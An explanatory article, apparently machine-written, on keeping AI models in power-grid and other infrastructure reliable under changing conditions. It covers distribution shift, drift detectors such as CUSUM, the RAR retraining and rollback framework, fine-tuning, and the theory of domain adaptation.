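# Transfer learning and time-adaptive learning in safety-critical AI: adapting to changing operating conditions

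## Why a deployed model stops fitting the system it serves

Transfer learning and time-adaptive learning are ways to keep a machine-learning model accurate when its operating conditions differ from those in its training data. Transfer learning uses what a model learned in one setting (the source) to learn another (the target) with less data than training from scratch would need. Time-adaptive learning repeatedly updates a model while it is in use and gives older observations less weight. Both have already been used to forecast electricity demand and wind power. Researchers now want similar adaptability in systems that recommend or take actions on power grids, railways and air traffic networks.

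In these safety-critical uses, a wrong output can contribute to a blackout or a collision, so operators test a system before they rely on it. But the operating conditions (the demand, weather, network layout, equipment and rules that the model has to handle) change after the test.

### What AI does in infrastructure today

Forecasting is the most established use. Supply on a grid has to match demand at every moment, so the operator needs to know hours ahead how much power people will use and how much wind and solar will supply. Danish utilities began using the Wind Power Prediction Tool in 1998. *Prediction of Wind Power Using Time-Varying Coefficient-Functions*, by Nielsen, Nielsen and Madsen, describes how it turns a weather forecast into a forecast of a wind farm's output up to two days ahead. ERCOT manages 90% of the electric load in Texas, and its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine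 Learning* (2025) lists two tools in current use: one forecasts battery charge and the consumption of large flexible loads, and the other detects anomalies in market prices. Six system operators from Australia, Europe and the United States exchanged information in September 2024, and most were exploring AI in their operations, according to ISON's *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024).

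Security assessment checks whether the grid would survive a fault. The usual standard, N-1, requires that the loss of any single element, such as a line or a transformer, leaves everything else within its limits. A trained model can estimate the answer faster than simulating every possible loss. *AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility network infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) cites Hydro-Québec, which has used decision trees and neural networks to assess whether its system would stay stable after a disturbance.

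People still make most of the decisions about how to respond to a problem. Swiss Federal Railways has software that monitors trains and offers routing options, but according to Mussi and colleagues, experienced staff still reschedule trains mainly by hand after a breakdown. Agents that learn to reroute trains or reconfigure a grid have so far worked mainly in simulators.

### GridOptions in the control room

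GridOptions is a tool that recommends actions in a working control room. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, built it for a part of the 110 kV network with little spare capacity. It looks for changes to the network's layout that would remedy problems. Inside a substation, lines attach to conductors called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to another. Opening the coupler splits the substation into two electrical nodes, so power takes different routes through the surrounding lines. This is far cheaper than paying power stations to change their output. But nine substations, each with several possible arrangements, give many more combinations over 24 hours than a person can try.

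The tool runs the evening before, using a model of the grid and forecasts of the next day's generation and demand. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe its steps in *GridOptions Tool*. A fast linear approximation, the "DC" load flow, first calculates the line loadings for every permitted layout in every hour. The tool then narrows the set, favouring layouts that stay within limits for many hours in a row. Next, it represents the day as a graph in which each node is one layout at one hour and each move to the following hour carries a penalty. It finds the paths with the lowest total penalty under many random weightings of the objectives, such as low line loading, few switching moments and few open couplers. This leaves some 20 to 30 varied plans, which a slower, more exact "AC" calculation checks. The check is needed because, as Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exact and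 Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, a DC result without overloads does not show that voltage margins, dynamic stability and protection are adequate. An AC load flow checks only some of these.

GridOptions relies on optimisation, and no part of this pipeline learns from data. Viebahn and colleagues mention machine learning only as a possible way to speed it up later. The tool only proposes plans. The operator compares them on a dashboard, chooses one or none, and arranges the switching. The developers found that simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10–20%, but this figure comes from first use, and they left the analysis over many congested days for a later article. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested the tool with all eight senior operators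 who use it. No one failed a task, and trust averaged 69 out of 100, but no session included a case where the tool proposed a poor plan.

An optimiser can also stop fitting the system it serves, even though it has no trained parameters to become outdated. It relies on forecasts from other sources, which can be wrong, and its list of candidate plans can become outdated. TenneT's developers used a fixed shortlist in the first deployment because a full daily run took too long and new, unfamiliar plans every evening would have overloaded the operators. They based the shortlist on an analysis of past days and planned to revise it about once a month, after going through the new plans with the operators. Between revisions, the shortlist may contain no good plan for a flow pattern that did not occur on those past days.

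GridOptions also serves as the worked example for AI4REALNET, a European project on power, rail and air traffic that runs, according to the University of Kassel, from October 2023 to March 2027. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, sort such systems by who acts:

- AI-assisted full human control: software gathers and combines information and may suggest options, and a person decides and acts.
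- Joint human-AI decision-making: both can decide and act, and each can learn from watching the other.
- Full AI-based control: software runs simple, well-understood functions on its own under a person's direction, and people must be able to take over if it fails.

GridOptions belongs to the first mode, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues want it to demonstrate reliability, robustness and explainability before anyone explores the other modes. Their framework requires AI to generalise to varying conditions and perform consistently across them, and has a regulatory officer check decisions against agreed indicators. The framework is so far more a design than a finding, and applying it to GridOptions mostly yields a list of what is missing, including any measure of the tool's own uncertainty. By September 2025 the project had defined 62 indicators and 12 test scenarios, according to CORDIS's *AI for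 REAL-world NETwork operation*. The learning agents that AI4REALNET (2026) lists for the power grid work in Grid2Op, a simulator.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Let x stand for everything a model receives as input and y for the correct output. The training data come from a joint distribution that splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) is how often each combination of inputs occurs. P(y | x) is how likely each output is, given those inputs. A distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution P(x, y) that the training data came from and the one in deployment.

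Sometimes only the distribution of inputs changes. Solar developers moved into the Dutch region that GridOptions covers, where land is relatively cheap, and operators began to see flows dominated by generation. The same power injections on the same grid layout still produce the same line loadings. A model that estimates those loadings would therefore receive inputs from a new P(x), while P(y | x) would stay the same. It can still go wrong, because training fitted its parameters to the inputs that were common in the training data and it now has to extrapolate.

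The frequency of outcomes can change too. As an invented example, suppose a model predicts transformer failures in a fleet where 1 transformer in 100 fails within a year, and one sensor pattern is 20 times as common in transformers about to fail as in sound ones. By Bayes's rule, a transformer with that pattern has a probability of failing of (0.01 × 20) / (0.01 × 20 + 0.99), or about 17%. Now the fleet ages and 4 in 100 fail. Failing and sound transformers each show the pattern as often as before, so P(x | y) is unchanged, but the same calculation now gives about 45%, while the old model still outputs 17%. P(y | x) has changed as well, but this case is treated separately because the failure rate alone accounts for the change, so an engineer who knows the new rate can correct the output without retraining.

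Concept drift is a change in the relation between a model's inputs and the correct output. Electricity demand in France during the 2020 lockdown is a clear example. Forecasting models used the calendar and the weather, and Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, report that these models performed poorly from the start of the pandemic. With offices empty, a mild Tuesday in March no longer implied the same demand as before. The drift is less obvious in wind power, where the same predicted wind speed comes to mean a different output as turbines age, the vegetation around them changes, and the weather service revises its forecasting model. Nielsen and colleagues thought the revisions to the forecasting model were perhaps the most important of these causes.

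*Optimal Adaptive Prediction Intervals for Electricity Load Forecasting in Distribution Systems* (2022) uses the term more broadly, for any unforeseen change in the statistics of the quantity being forecast. In its experiments, forecasters trained only once did worse when training and test data came from different distributions, while a method that kept learning adapted. The experimenters produced the shift by swapping the training set, so the experiments test abrupt mismatch and tell little about slow drift.

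The timing of a change matters as much as its kind. Some changes are sudden, such as a lockdown or a switch to a new weather model. Others are gradual, such as the ageing of a turbine, and some recur. For example, a warmer day raises electricity demand in July, where people run air conditioning, and lowers it in January, where they heat with electricity. This reversal counts as drift every year for a model fitted only to the last few weeks, but not for one that takes temperature as an input and is fitted to several years of data.

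Real episodes mix these types. The data in *In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting* (2023) show that Portugal's lockdown lowered electricity load and changed its yearly distribution from two peaks to one. *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19* (Prabowo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) follows a building complex in central Melbourne whose load shifted abruptly in the first lockdown and did not fully return to its old pattern afterwards. Someone watching the load in the first week could not have known whether to wait for the old pattern or learn the new one. A drift detector would not have settled the question, because it only signals that the data have changed.

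### Transfer, repeated updating, or one broad model

Obst and colleagues used both methods on the French problem. For time-adaptive learning, they adjusted their models with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that corrects an estimate a little with each new measurement. They also transferred knowledge from Italy's lockdown to anticipate how French behaviour would change. A further remedy was fine-tuning, or continuing to train some or all of an existing model's parameters on data from the new setting.

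Transfer learning is used when someone needs a model for a new setting, such as a new wind farm or a country facing a crisis that another country has already been through. It requires a trained source model, at least a little data from the target, and some reason to think that the source and target are alike. It may happen once per site, and the model can then stay fixed. Time-adaptive learning updates the model with each new measurement, so with hourly data the model can change 24 times a day. It requires a steady supply of measurements whose correct answers arrive soon enough to be useful.

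In the older literature, Nielsen and colleagues used "adaptive in time" for a method that gives old observations less weight. The standard approach multiplies each observation's weight at every time step by a constant below 1, called the forgetting factor. They modified that rule so that what the model has learned about a given wind speed and direction loses weight only when new data for similar wind arrive. Without this change, estimates for rare wind conditions could jump abruptly. Mussi and colleagues use "adaptive" more loosely, for AI that adjusts online to changing conditions, new data and, if possible, human feedback, so a system can fit their description without any rule for how quickly old data lose weight.

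Training one model on a wide enough range of conditions can also avoid the need for updates. This works best when only P(x) changes, because the training data can then include the unusual inputs in advance. Concept drift is harder to handle this way, because the same inputs have different correct outputs at different times. Suppose electricity demand on a mild Tuesday is 50 gigawatts in normal times and 42 in a lockdown. If a model is trained on equal amounts of both and its inputs don't distinguish them, it minimizes squared error by predicting 46, which is wrong by 4 gigawatts on every such day. An extra input that marks lockdowns would fix this, but only if it was included before the first lockdown.

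Methods for generalising to unseen conditions also commonly need training data from several distinct settings, or labelled data from the target for tuning and validation, according to *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026). The paper also describes problems with adapting during extreme events, when informative samples are scarce, correct answers may arrive late and rapid updates can be unstable. A two-day storm can be over before there is enough data to learn from. For such an event, a broad fixed model seems the better choice if its training data include similar events.

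### Validation and the approved version

Validation is the testing and review that shows, before a system goes into use, that it meets its requirements for a stated purpose. Part of what it measures is expected error. For a model f and operating conditions with distribution P, that is

R(f, P) = E[ loss(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from P.

The tester estimates R from a finite sample of cases and, for safety, also examines the worst of them, because a good average can hide a rare disaster. Both results apply only to the f and P that were tested. New parameters make a different f, even if the product keeps its name, and new conditions make a different P. This is why approval covers a particular version used under stated conditions, though the law may add further duties. The first version of GridOptions covered nine substations, with at most three couplers open at once and a person making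 every choice. Evidence from that setup does not show that the tool would be safe on a larger grid or with nobody checking its plans.

The simplest way to keep the evidence valid is to forbid changes. Ricardo Chavarriaga, a member of the AI4REALNET project at ZHAW, a Swiss university of applied sciences, described the traditional practice for safety-critical AI as "trained, tested and then frozen", and said the project's goal is systems that can adapt and improve. In one of the project's rail use cases, the human operator who monitors an automatic rescheduling system also identifies when it needs retraining.

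Freezing f does not stop P from changing. The frozen model has been tested, but its error under the new conditions is unknown and may be growing. An update can reduce that error, but it puts an untested model into service, fitted to whatever recent data was available. In March 2020, French forecasters were using models fitted to long records, and these were performing poorly. Any model fitted to the lockdown itself had only a few days of data at first.

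## Detecting a change and choosing a response

An operator who suspects that conditions have changed can compare the model's recent inputs or errors with earlier ones. A drift detector is software that makes such a comparison continuously. Inputs are available immediately, but errors show more directly whether the model still works. Calculating errors requires the correct answers, which arrive later.

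### Detectors that watch inputs

A two-sample test compares a reference sample, usually from the training data, with a recent sample. It calculates how likely a difference this large would be if both came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one input at a time. For each sample, it computes a curve showing the share of values below each level, then measures the largest gap between the two curves. KSWIN, a common drift detector, repeats the test on a sliding window of recent data.

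These tests raise many alarms that don't matter. With n independent values in each sample, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test signals a change at the 5% level when the gap exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). That threshold is 10.5 percentage points for a week of half-hourly readings (n = 336) but only 1.5 points for a year of them (n = 17,520), and a forecaster may still perform well after so small a change. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies, reports that two-sample tests raise too many alarms unless a domain expert has set the thresholds.

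Tests on inputs can also miss the changes that matter most. During the French lockdown, the calendar and weather inputs stayed normal, so testing them would have found no change even though the demand forecasts had become inaccurate. Tests on single inputs can also miss a change in how readings follow one another. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, found that redrawing an input's values at random could leave its mean and variance almost the same, so they added a check on the typical change from one reading to the next.

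### Detectors that watch errors

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up errors in the same direction until the total is too large to put down to chance. Let z(t) be the forecast error at step t, minus its usual mean and divided by its usual standard deviation. Two totals start at zero, one for each direction:

C⁺(t) = max(0, C⁺(t−1) + z(t) − k)

C⁻(t) = max(0, C⁻(t−1) − z(t) − k)

The detector signals when either total exceeds a threshold h. The slack k absorbs ordinary noise. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) recommends setting k to half the shift one wants to detect, because the detector reacts slowly to large shifts when k is smaller and to small shifts when k is larger.

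For example, a half-hourly demand forecast might have errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with k = 0.5 and h = 5. If the first three errors are 1.3, 0.2 and 1.9, C⁺ goes to 0.8, then 0.5, then 1.9. While the forecast is unbiased, subtracting the slack k at each step keeps bringing C⁺ back towards zero. If the forecast becomes biased by one standard deviation, z averages 1 and C⁺ rises by about 0.5 per step, so it should reach 5 after roughly 10 steps.

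SAS, a statistical software company, publishes a table of these averages that gives 10.38 steps for this shift and 465.44 steps between false alarms. An online textbook chapter, *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, reports the same two values and compares CUSUM with a plain rule that signals whenever a single error exceeds three standard deviations. With half an hour per step, the averages are:

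| Shift in mean error (standard deviations) | CUSUM, steps | CUSUM, time | Three-sigma rule, steps | Three-sigma rule, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 465.44 | 232.7 hours (9.7 days) | 370.40 | 185.2 hours (7.7 days) |
| 0.5 | 38.00 | 19.0 hours (0.8 days) | 155.22 | 77.6 hours (3.2 days) |
| 1 | 10.38 | 5.2 hours (0.2 days) | 43.89 | 21.9 hours (0.9 days) |
| 3 | 2.57 | 1.3 hours (0.05 days) | 2.00 | 1.0 hour (0.04 days) |

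CUSUM is much faster on small shifts and slightly slower on large ones, so some operators run both.

A false alarm every 9.7 days means about 38 a year from one forecast. An operator who monitors 100 substations this way would get about ten a day and would probably start ignoring them. According to the SAS table, raising the threshold to 6 lengthens the average gap to 26.6 days and increases the delay for a one-standard-deviation shift only from 5.2 to 6.2 hours. Simulations by SigmaXL, another software vendor, show large variation around these averages. Waiting times for false alarms are roughly exponential, so with a mean of 9.7 days, about half would be shorter than 6.7 days.

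The published figures also assume independent, normally distributed errors with a known mean and standard deviation. Real forecast errors are rarely independent. If the weather forecast was too warm at 10:00, it was probably too warm at 10:30, and the demand errors will have the same sign. Runs of same-sign errors push the total up even without drift, so false alarms are more frequent than the table shows. A practical remedy is to run the detector over a long stretch of past data from normal operation and raise h until the false-alarm rate is tolerable.

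Page–Hinkley works much like CUSUM but estimates the usual mean from the data as they arrive, so it needs no separate record of normal operation. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values and tries splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part and signals a change. The window therefore grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change.

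A detector that monitors the average error can also miss some changes. If errors grow equally in both directions, their mean stays at zero, and a CUSUM on the signed error may take a long time to signal. A second CUSUM on the size of the errors can detect this growth. Local failures are harder to detect, because a badly wrong forecast at one substation may barely change the regional average. No error-based detector provides evidence about conditions that haven't occurred since deployment.

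### When correct answers come late or never

Any delay in receiving the correct answers adds to the detection time. If metered demand arrives a day late, the 5.2 hours in the table become 29.2. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, notes that correct answers are often unavailable while a system is running, so engineers monitor changes in the inputs and predictions instead. These changes can't reveal concept drift if the inputs stay the same, because a fixed model then makes the same predictions as before.

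Infrastructure tasks differ a great deal in how soon their predictions can be checked, and in whether they can be checked at all. Demand forecasts can be checked against meter readings, usually soon. A prediction that a transformer will not fail within a year takes a year to confirm. If the operator replaces the transformer because of a warning, nobody learns whether it would have failed. In security assessment, the fault being assessed seldom happens, but a slower simulation can check the prediction if its grid model is up to date.

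### Faults that look like drift

Suppose demand is 40 gigawatts at 15°C and rises by 0.5 gigawatts for every degree the temperature falls. The temperature sensor sticks at 15°C while the weather cools to 5°C. Demand is now 45 gigawatts, but the model still forecasts 40, and an error detector soon signals a change. If an engineer retrains the model only on data from those days, it learns that a reading of 15°C goes with 45 gigawatts. Once a technician repairs the sensor, the model will overestimate demand by 5 gigawatts on the next 15°C day.

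The fault changes P(x), the distribution of recorded inputs, but not P(y | x), the true relation between temperature and demand. Retraining therefore fits the model to a relation that exists only in the faulty records. A broken demand meter causes a similar problem by corrupting the recorded outputs, which makes a good forecast look wrong.

The alarm alone doesn't show which of these cases has occurred. Leest and colleagues describe an online shop where visits by younger users suddenly drop. The cause might be a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, which is harmless, or a competitor's sale, which calls for retraining. It might also be an unannounced change in the data format, which calls for a repair. Telling these causes apart takes information from outside the model, such as maintenance logs or readings from a second sensor nearby. On a grid, physics also helps, because the power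 flowing into a substation has to equal the power flowing out, apart from small losses. A meter whose readings break this balance is suspect.

Sadeghian and colleagues automated part of this check. Their software flags an input if its mean or variance moves more than three standard deviations from the baseline, if too many values are missing, or if the reading freezes. The freeze limit differs for each input because some normally stay constant for a time, such as a solar farm's output at night. In one test, the researchers replaced inputs with random values, and the software detected 99.9% of the corrupted records. In another, they changed the units of some values and deleted others, keeping the changes within the software's limits. The software detected 0.5% of the corrupted records, and the corruption added 4.1 percentage points of error.

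### Choosing among four responses

Retraining makes sense when the change is real, seems likely to last, and has produced enough reliable data to learn from. If any of this is in doubt, the operator can ask someone to investigate the cause, but the old model keeps running in the meantime, along with any errors the change has introduced.

Reverting to the previous version helps if the trouble began with an update. It doesn't help if the weather service has changed its model, because the previous version was also fitted to the old weather model, or if a sensor is stuck, because the previous version reads the same sensor. In these cases an operator needs something that doesn't depend on the doubtful input. For a forecast, that could be last week's demand at the same hour. A system that acts needs a fallback controller that is simpler and already verified to take over.

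### How "Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?" makes the choice

The framework of Sadeghian and colleagues, RAR for short, turns three of these responses into explicit rules. It has no fallback controller. RAR retrains only if the situation passes three gates:

- A drift detector has signalled.
- Correct answers have arrived for at least 70% of the training window, which starts at the estimated onset of the drift.
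- The model's accuracy has fallen by at least 5 percentage points from its level before the drift.

If the detector has signalled a change but one of the other gates fails, RAR alerts a person and keeps the current model. A new model first handles 20% of cases until the true outcomes of 300 of them are known, then all cases until 600 more outcomes are known. RAR rolls back to the old model if the new one is clearly less accurate, if the inputs look corrupted, or if the new one does worse than always predicting the most common outcome. After a rollback, RAR blocks retraining for a while. If corrupted inputs caused the rollback, the block ends early once 200 records in a row look clean. If poor accuracy caused it, a severe further drop in accuracy can lift the block.

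The researchers compared RAR with six simpler policies on 13 data streams, eight of them real and five with drift or corruption added. They scored each policy by its number of correct predictions minus a penalty for each action, where ρ is the penalty for one retrain in units of one wrong prediction. RAR was not always at least as good as the alternatives, contrary to the researchers' expectations. At ρ = 1, the highest average score on every stream came from retraining either on a fixed schedule or at every alarm. RAR outscored both of these policies and the policy of never retraining on only four streams, and only at higher values of ρ. It did so for ρ from 41 to 1,013 on one of these streams and from 237 to 961 on another.

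RAR did retrain less often before the added drift began. On a stream with one abrupt change, it retrained 60 times before that change over 30 runs, compared with 510 times for retraining at every alarm. Some of those early retrains may have been justified, since the underlying data drifted too. RAR still had the lower score on that stream at ρ = 1.

The rollback results are weaker. On the stream with subtle corruption, RAR rolled back after the corruption began in 22 of 30 runs, yet it scored 25,819 points lower than retraining at every alarm did, on a stream of 539,383 records. Removing the staged trial, which also removed any chance of rollback, raised RAR's score on 11 of the 13 streams at ρ = 1, because the trial had rejected many new models that would have helped. Early release from a corruption block improved accuracy in one follow-up test, to 67.0% from 62.5% with a fixed waiting period.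 The researchers had built that stream to trigger the mechanism after an earlier test showed no benefit, so the result shows that early release can help, but not how often.

### Applying the rules to infrastructure

RAR is slow on half-hourly data. With its default settings and answers that arrive 800 records late, a full cycle from drift to accepted update takes about 6,390 records, or 133 days for a single series. It would still take 83 days if answers arrived immediately. On the experiment's stream of half-hourly Australian electricity prices, the detector signalled about every 1,678 records, or 35 days, so the next alarm would typically come long before the cycle finished. RAR scored 32,623 on this stream, compared with 33,157 for retraining on a schedule and 32,430 for never retraining.

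Shorter trials would speed this up but give weaker evidence. The researchers calculated that reliably detecting a one-point difference in accuracy takes 3,391 cases, or 71 days, if exactly one of the two models is right in 10% of cases. An operator could pool data from many sites, though sites that have the same weather don't provide independent evidence.

The cost of retraining is also hard to capture in a single ρ. For infrastructure it includes revalidation, which could put ρ inside the range where RAR did well, or above it, where doing nothing scored better. The experiment also weighted every wrong prediction equally. On a grid, most errors do little harm but a few could contribute to a blackout, so a staged trial might still be worthwhile there even though it lowered the score in the experiment. An operator could avoid exposing the grid to an untried model by using shadow operation,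 in which the new model runs on live data without affecting the grid.

RAR's accuracy rules do not work when failures are rare. In a fleet of 1,000 transformers, of which 10 fail each year, a model that used to identify all 10 failures and now misses every one has lost only 1 percentage point of accuracy, which is too little to open RAR's third gate. A new model that catches 8 of the 10 and raises 40 false alarms would be correct for 958 transformers (95.8%), while predicting "no failure" every time would be correct for 990 (99%). RAR would therefore reject the useful model. A score that gives missed failures much more weight would fix this, and the researchers' software supports unequal error costs, although they tested only equal ones. But the first stage of the trial includes only a fifth of the fleet, so the comparison would still be based on about two failures a year.

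## Transfer learning: carrying a model to a new grid, site or machine

An operator who decides to retrain often has little data from the new conditions. A wind farm that opened last month has a few weeks of records, and a grid that lost a substation yesterday has almost none under its new layout. Transfer learning makes up for the shortage by using a model or data from a source with plenty of records, as when French forecasters drew on data from Italy's lockdown.

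Engineers transfer models to a new grid, site or machine in three main ways. They can fine-tune an existing model on target data, train a network whose internal features are similar for source and target data, or train models for many machines together so that they share most of their parameters. These methods need different amounts of labelled target data, meaning records that include the correct output, such as metered demand.

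### Fine-tuning the last layer or the whole network

A neural network passes its inputs through a series of layers. Each hidden layer computes intermediate numbers, called features, and the last layer combines the final features into an output. Fine-tuning usually adjusts the source model's parameters in small steps, so they stay near their starting values.

The engineer has to choose which layers to retrain. A small network with eight inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and one output has 1,377 parameters, but only 33 of them are in the last layer. If the engineer freezes the rest, a few hundred records may be enough to fit those 33, but the model can then only reweight the features it already has. This works if a new turbine produces 10% less power than the old one at every wind speed, but not if the target has a pattern that no existing feature represents, such as solar power flowing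 backwards through a substation at midday. Retraining all the layers can produce new features, but it takes more data, and with too little the model may fit the quirks of a few unusual weeks.

Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Adaptation to the failed ML model*, compared these options at a 660-megawatt thermal power plant. The plant's air preheater uses exhaust gas to warm incoming air. A network estimated the drop in gas pressure across the preheater from eight temperature and oxygen readings. The researchers trained one version on two 5-day batches of January data and another on two 8-day batches. They planned to update a model once its daily error exceeded twice its original test error three times in a row, and both versions reached that limit between 7 and 10 April. Each update used the batch in which the model failed and the batch before it, for a total of 10 or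 16 days of data. The researchers then tested the updated models on the rest of April.

Besides last-layer and all-layer fine-tuning, they tried an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several versions of the model. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight:

| Model | 5-day batches | 8-day batches |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, January test data | 0.0381 | 0.0385 |
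| Last layer updated | 0.0400 | 0.0537 |
| All layers updated | 0.0674 | 0.0384 |
| Ensemble | 0.0564 | 0.0652 |

In Ashraf and colleagues' results for 5-day batches, updating the last layer gave the lowest error and also the lowest mean absolute error (0.0321, compared with 0.0414 for the ensemble). This contradicts their conclusion that the ensemble was the most accurate with batches of that size. The results fit the usual expectation that it is better to change few parameters when data are scarce and all of them when there are more data. However, the experiment covers only one failure of one piece of equipment. The plant data also had a reading every 10 minutes in January and every 8 minutes in April, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that change from drift in the plant itself.

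The researchers also checked which inputs influenced each model most. The ranking stayed nearly the same for all three kinds of update, and one temperature reading was generally the most important. However, in two versions with little data from the new conditions, another temperature reading temporarily gained importance. A stable ranking is poor evidence that an update has worked, because the error with 5-day batches was still 69% higher for the all-layer update than for the last-layer one.

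### Aligning source and target features

Fine-tuning needs labelled target data. Feature alignment can in principle do without, because it compares only inputs. The engineer trains a network on labelled source data and adds a penalty for any difference between the features it computes from source inputs and those it computes from target inputs:

training loss = source loss + w · (difference between feature distributions)

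The weight w sets how much the alignment matters. If the features have the same distribution in both settings, a last layer fitted to the source may also work on the target.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is one way to measure the difference. Take a function of the features, average it over the source cases and over the target cases, and note the gap between the two averages. MMD is the largest gap that any function in a chosen family can produce. A kernel k(a, b) defines the family. It measures how similar two feature vectors are, and a common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

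k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

This equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width σ. With s and s′ standing for source cases and t and t′ for target cases, the squared MMD is

MMD² = mean k(s, s′) + mean k(t, t′) − 2 · mean k(s, t)

Suppose the network computes a single feature that is 0 for every source case and 1 for every target case, and σ is 1. Cases within each setting are identical, so the first two averages are 1. The average between settings is exp(−0.5), or 0.607, which gives an MMD² of 0.787. If training moves the target feature to 0.1, MMD² falls to about 0.01.

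Adversarial alignment replaces this formula with a second network, the discriminator, which predicts from the features whether a case came from the source or the target. As *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) explains, the engineer trains the feature layers to increase the discriminator's errors. The same layers must also keep the source loss low. Once the discriminator does no better than guessing, it cannot distinguish source features from target features. This training can be unstable because the two networks have opposing objectives.

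### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out when a model with a low error on the source will also have a low error on the target. Their result applies to a model h that sorts cases into two classes, such as stable and unstable:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + ε*

The left side is the target error, the share of target cases that h gets wrong. The right side has three parts:

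- **Source error, ε_S(h).** This is the share of source cases that h gets wrong, which an engineer can measure with labelled source data.
- **Divergence, d(S, T).** Take two models of the type in use and count how often they disagree on source inputs and how often on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates that any pair of models can produce. Estimating it takes no labels.
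- **Joint error, ε\*.** This is the source error plus the target error of the single model that does best on both together. It is low only if one rule works in both settings, and measuring it takes target labels.

To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint model. On a target case, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their disagreement rate on the target. By the definition of divergence, their disagreement rate is at most ½ d(S, T) higher on the target than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, because ε* is the sum of the source and target errors of h*.

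If the source error is 2%, half the divergence is 5 percentage points and the joint error is 1%, the target error is at most 8%. If the joint error is 30% instead, the limit rises to 37%, even though the source error is still 2%.

To estimate a divergence, Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better it separates them, the larger the estimated divergence. A classifier that gets 30% of each group wrong gives an estimate of 2 × (1 − 0.3 − 0.3) = 0.8. The bound includes half the divergence, so this term alone would add 40 percentage points.

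Estimating the divergence from a finite sample adds another term to the bound:

4 · √[ (2V · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ]

Here m is the number of unlabelled cases from each setting, V measures how flexible the type of model is, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. For a linear classifier with nine inputs (V = 10), 10,000 cases from each setting and δ = 5%, the term equals 0.57, so the guarantee would allow a target error of 57% even if every other term were zero. The bound can help explain why a transfer might fail, but it is far too loose to show that a particular model is safe.

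### Why aligned features can still give wrong labels

Feature alignment reduces the divergence, and training on labelled source data reduces the source error. Neither step controls the joint error, which alignment can increase.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 for inputs above −½ and 0 for the rest. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 for inputs below 1½ and 0 for the rest. A rule that outputs 1 between −½ and 1½ and 0 elsewhere labels every source and target input correctly, so the joint error is zero.

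Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input aligns the two settings. Both sets of inputs are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the divergence is zero. But source cases have label 1 above ½ and label 0 below it, while target cases have the reverse. Any output is therefore right for one setting and wrong for the other, so a classifier's two error rates always add up to 100%. A classifier that is perfect on the source gets every target case wrong. On a power grid, something similar would happen if the alignment matched heavily loaded source cases with lightly loaded target cases.

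Alignment also causes errors when class proportions differ between source and target. Suppose 10% of source cases and 50% of target cases are unstable. If the features have the same distribution in both, any classifier that uses them flags the same share of cases in each. A classifier that correctly flags the unstable 10% of source cases also flags 10% of target cases, so it misses at least 40 of the 50 unstable cases in every 100 target cases.

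Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this limit:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

Here d_Y is the distance between the label frequencies in the two settings and d_Z is the distance between their feature distributions, both on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The formula applies when d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. In the example, it gives a combined error of at least 7%. This bound is much weaker than the 40% from direct counting, but it also holds when the alignment is imperfect.

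They then tested adversarial alignment on digit images from three collections whose label frequencies differ. Accuracy on the target rose within the first 10 training iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source kept rising. An engineer with no target labels would see only the rising source accuracy and would not know when to stop training. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a supporting finding that the best joint error was much higher on adversarially aligned features than on those of an ordinary pre-trained image network.

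One remedy is to align each class separately, so that unstable source cases match unstable target cases. To do this reliably, the engineer again needs labels showing which target cases are unstable.

### Transient stability after a change in the grid

A short circuit makes some generators on a grid speed up relative to others. If they don't synchronise again, protection equipment disconnects them, and a blackout can follow. Transient stability assessment predicts whether the generators will stay synchronised after a fault such as a short circuit. Detailed simulation can predict this but is too slow to use during the fault, so researchers train neural networks to predict the outcome from voltages measured around the time of the fault.

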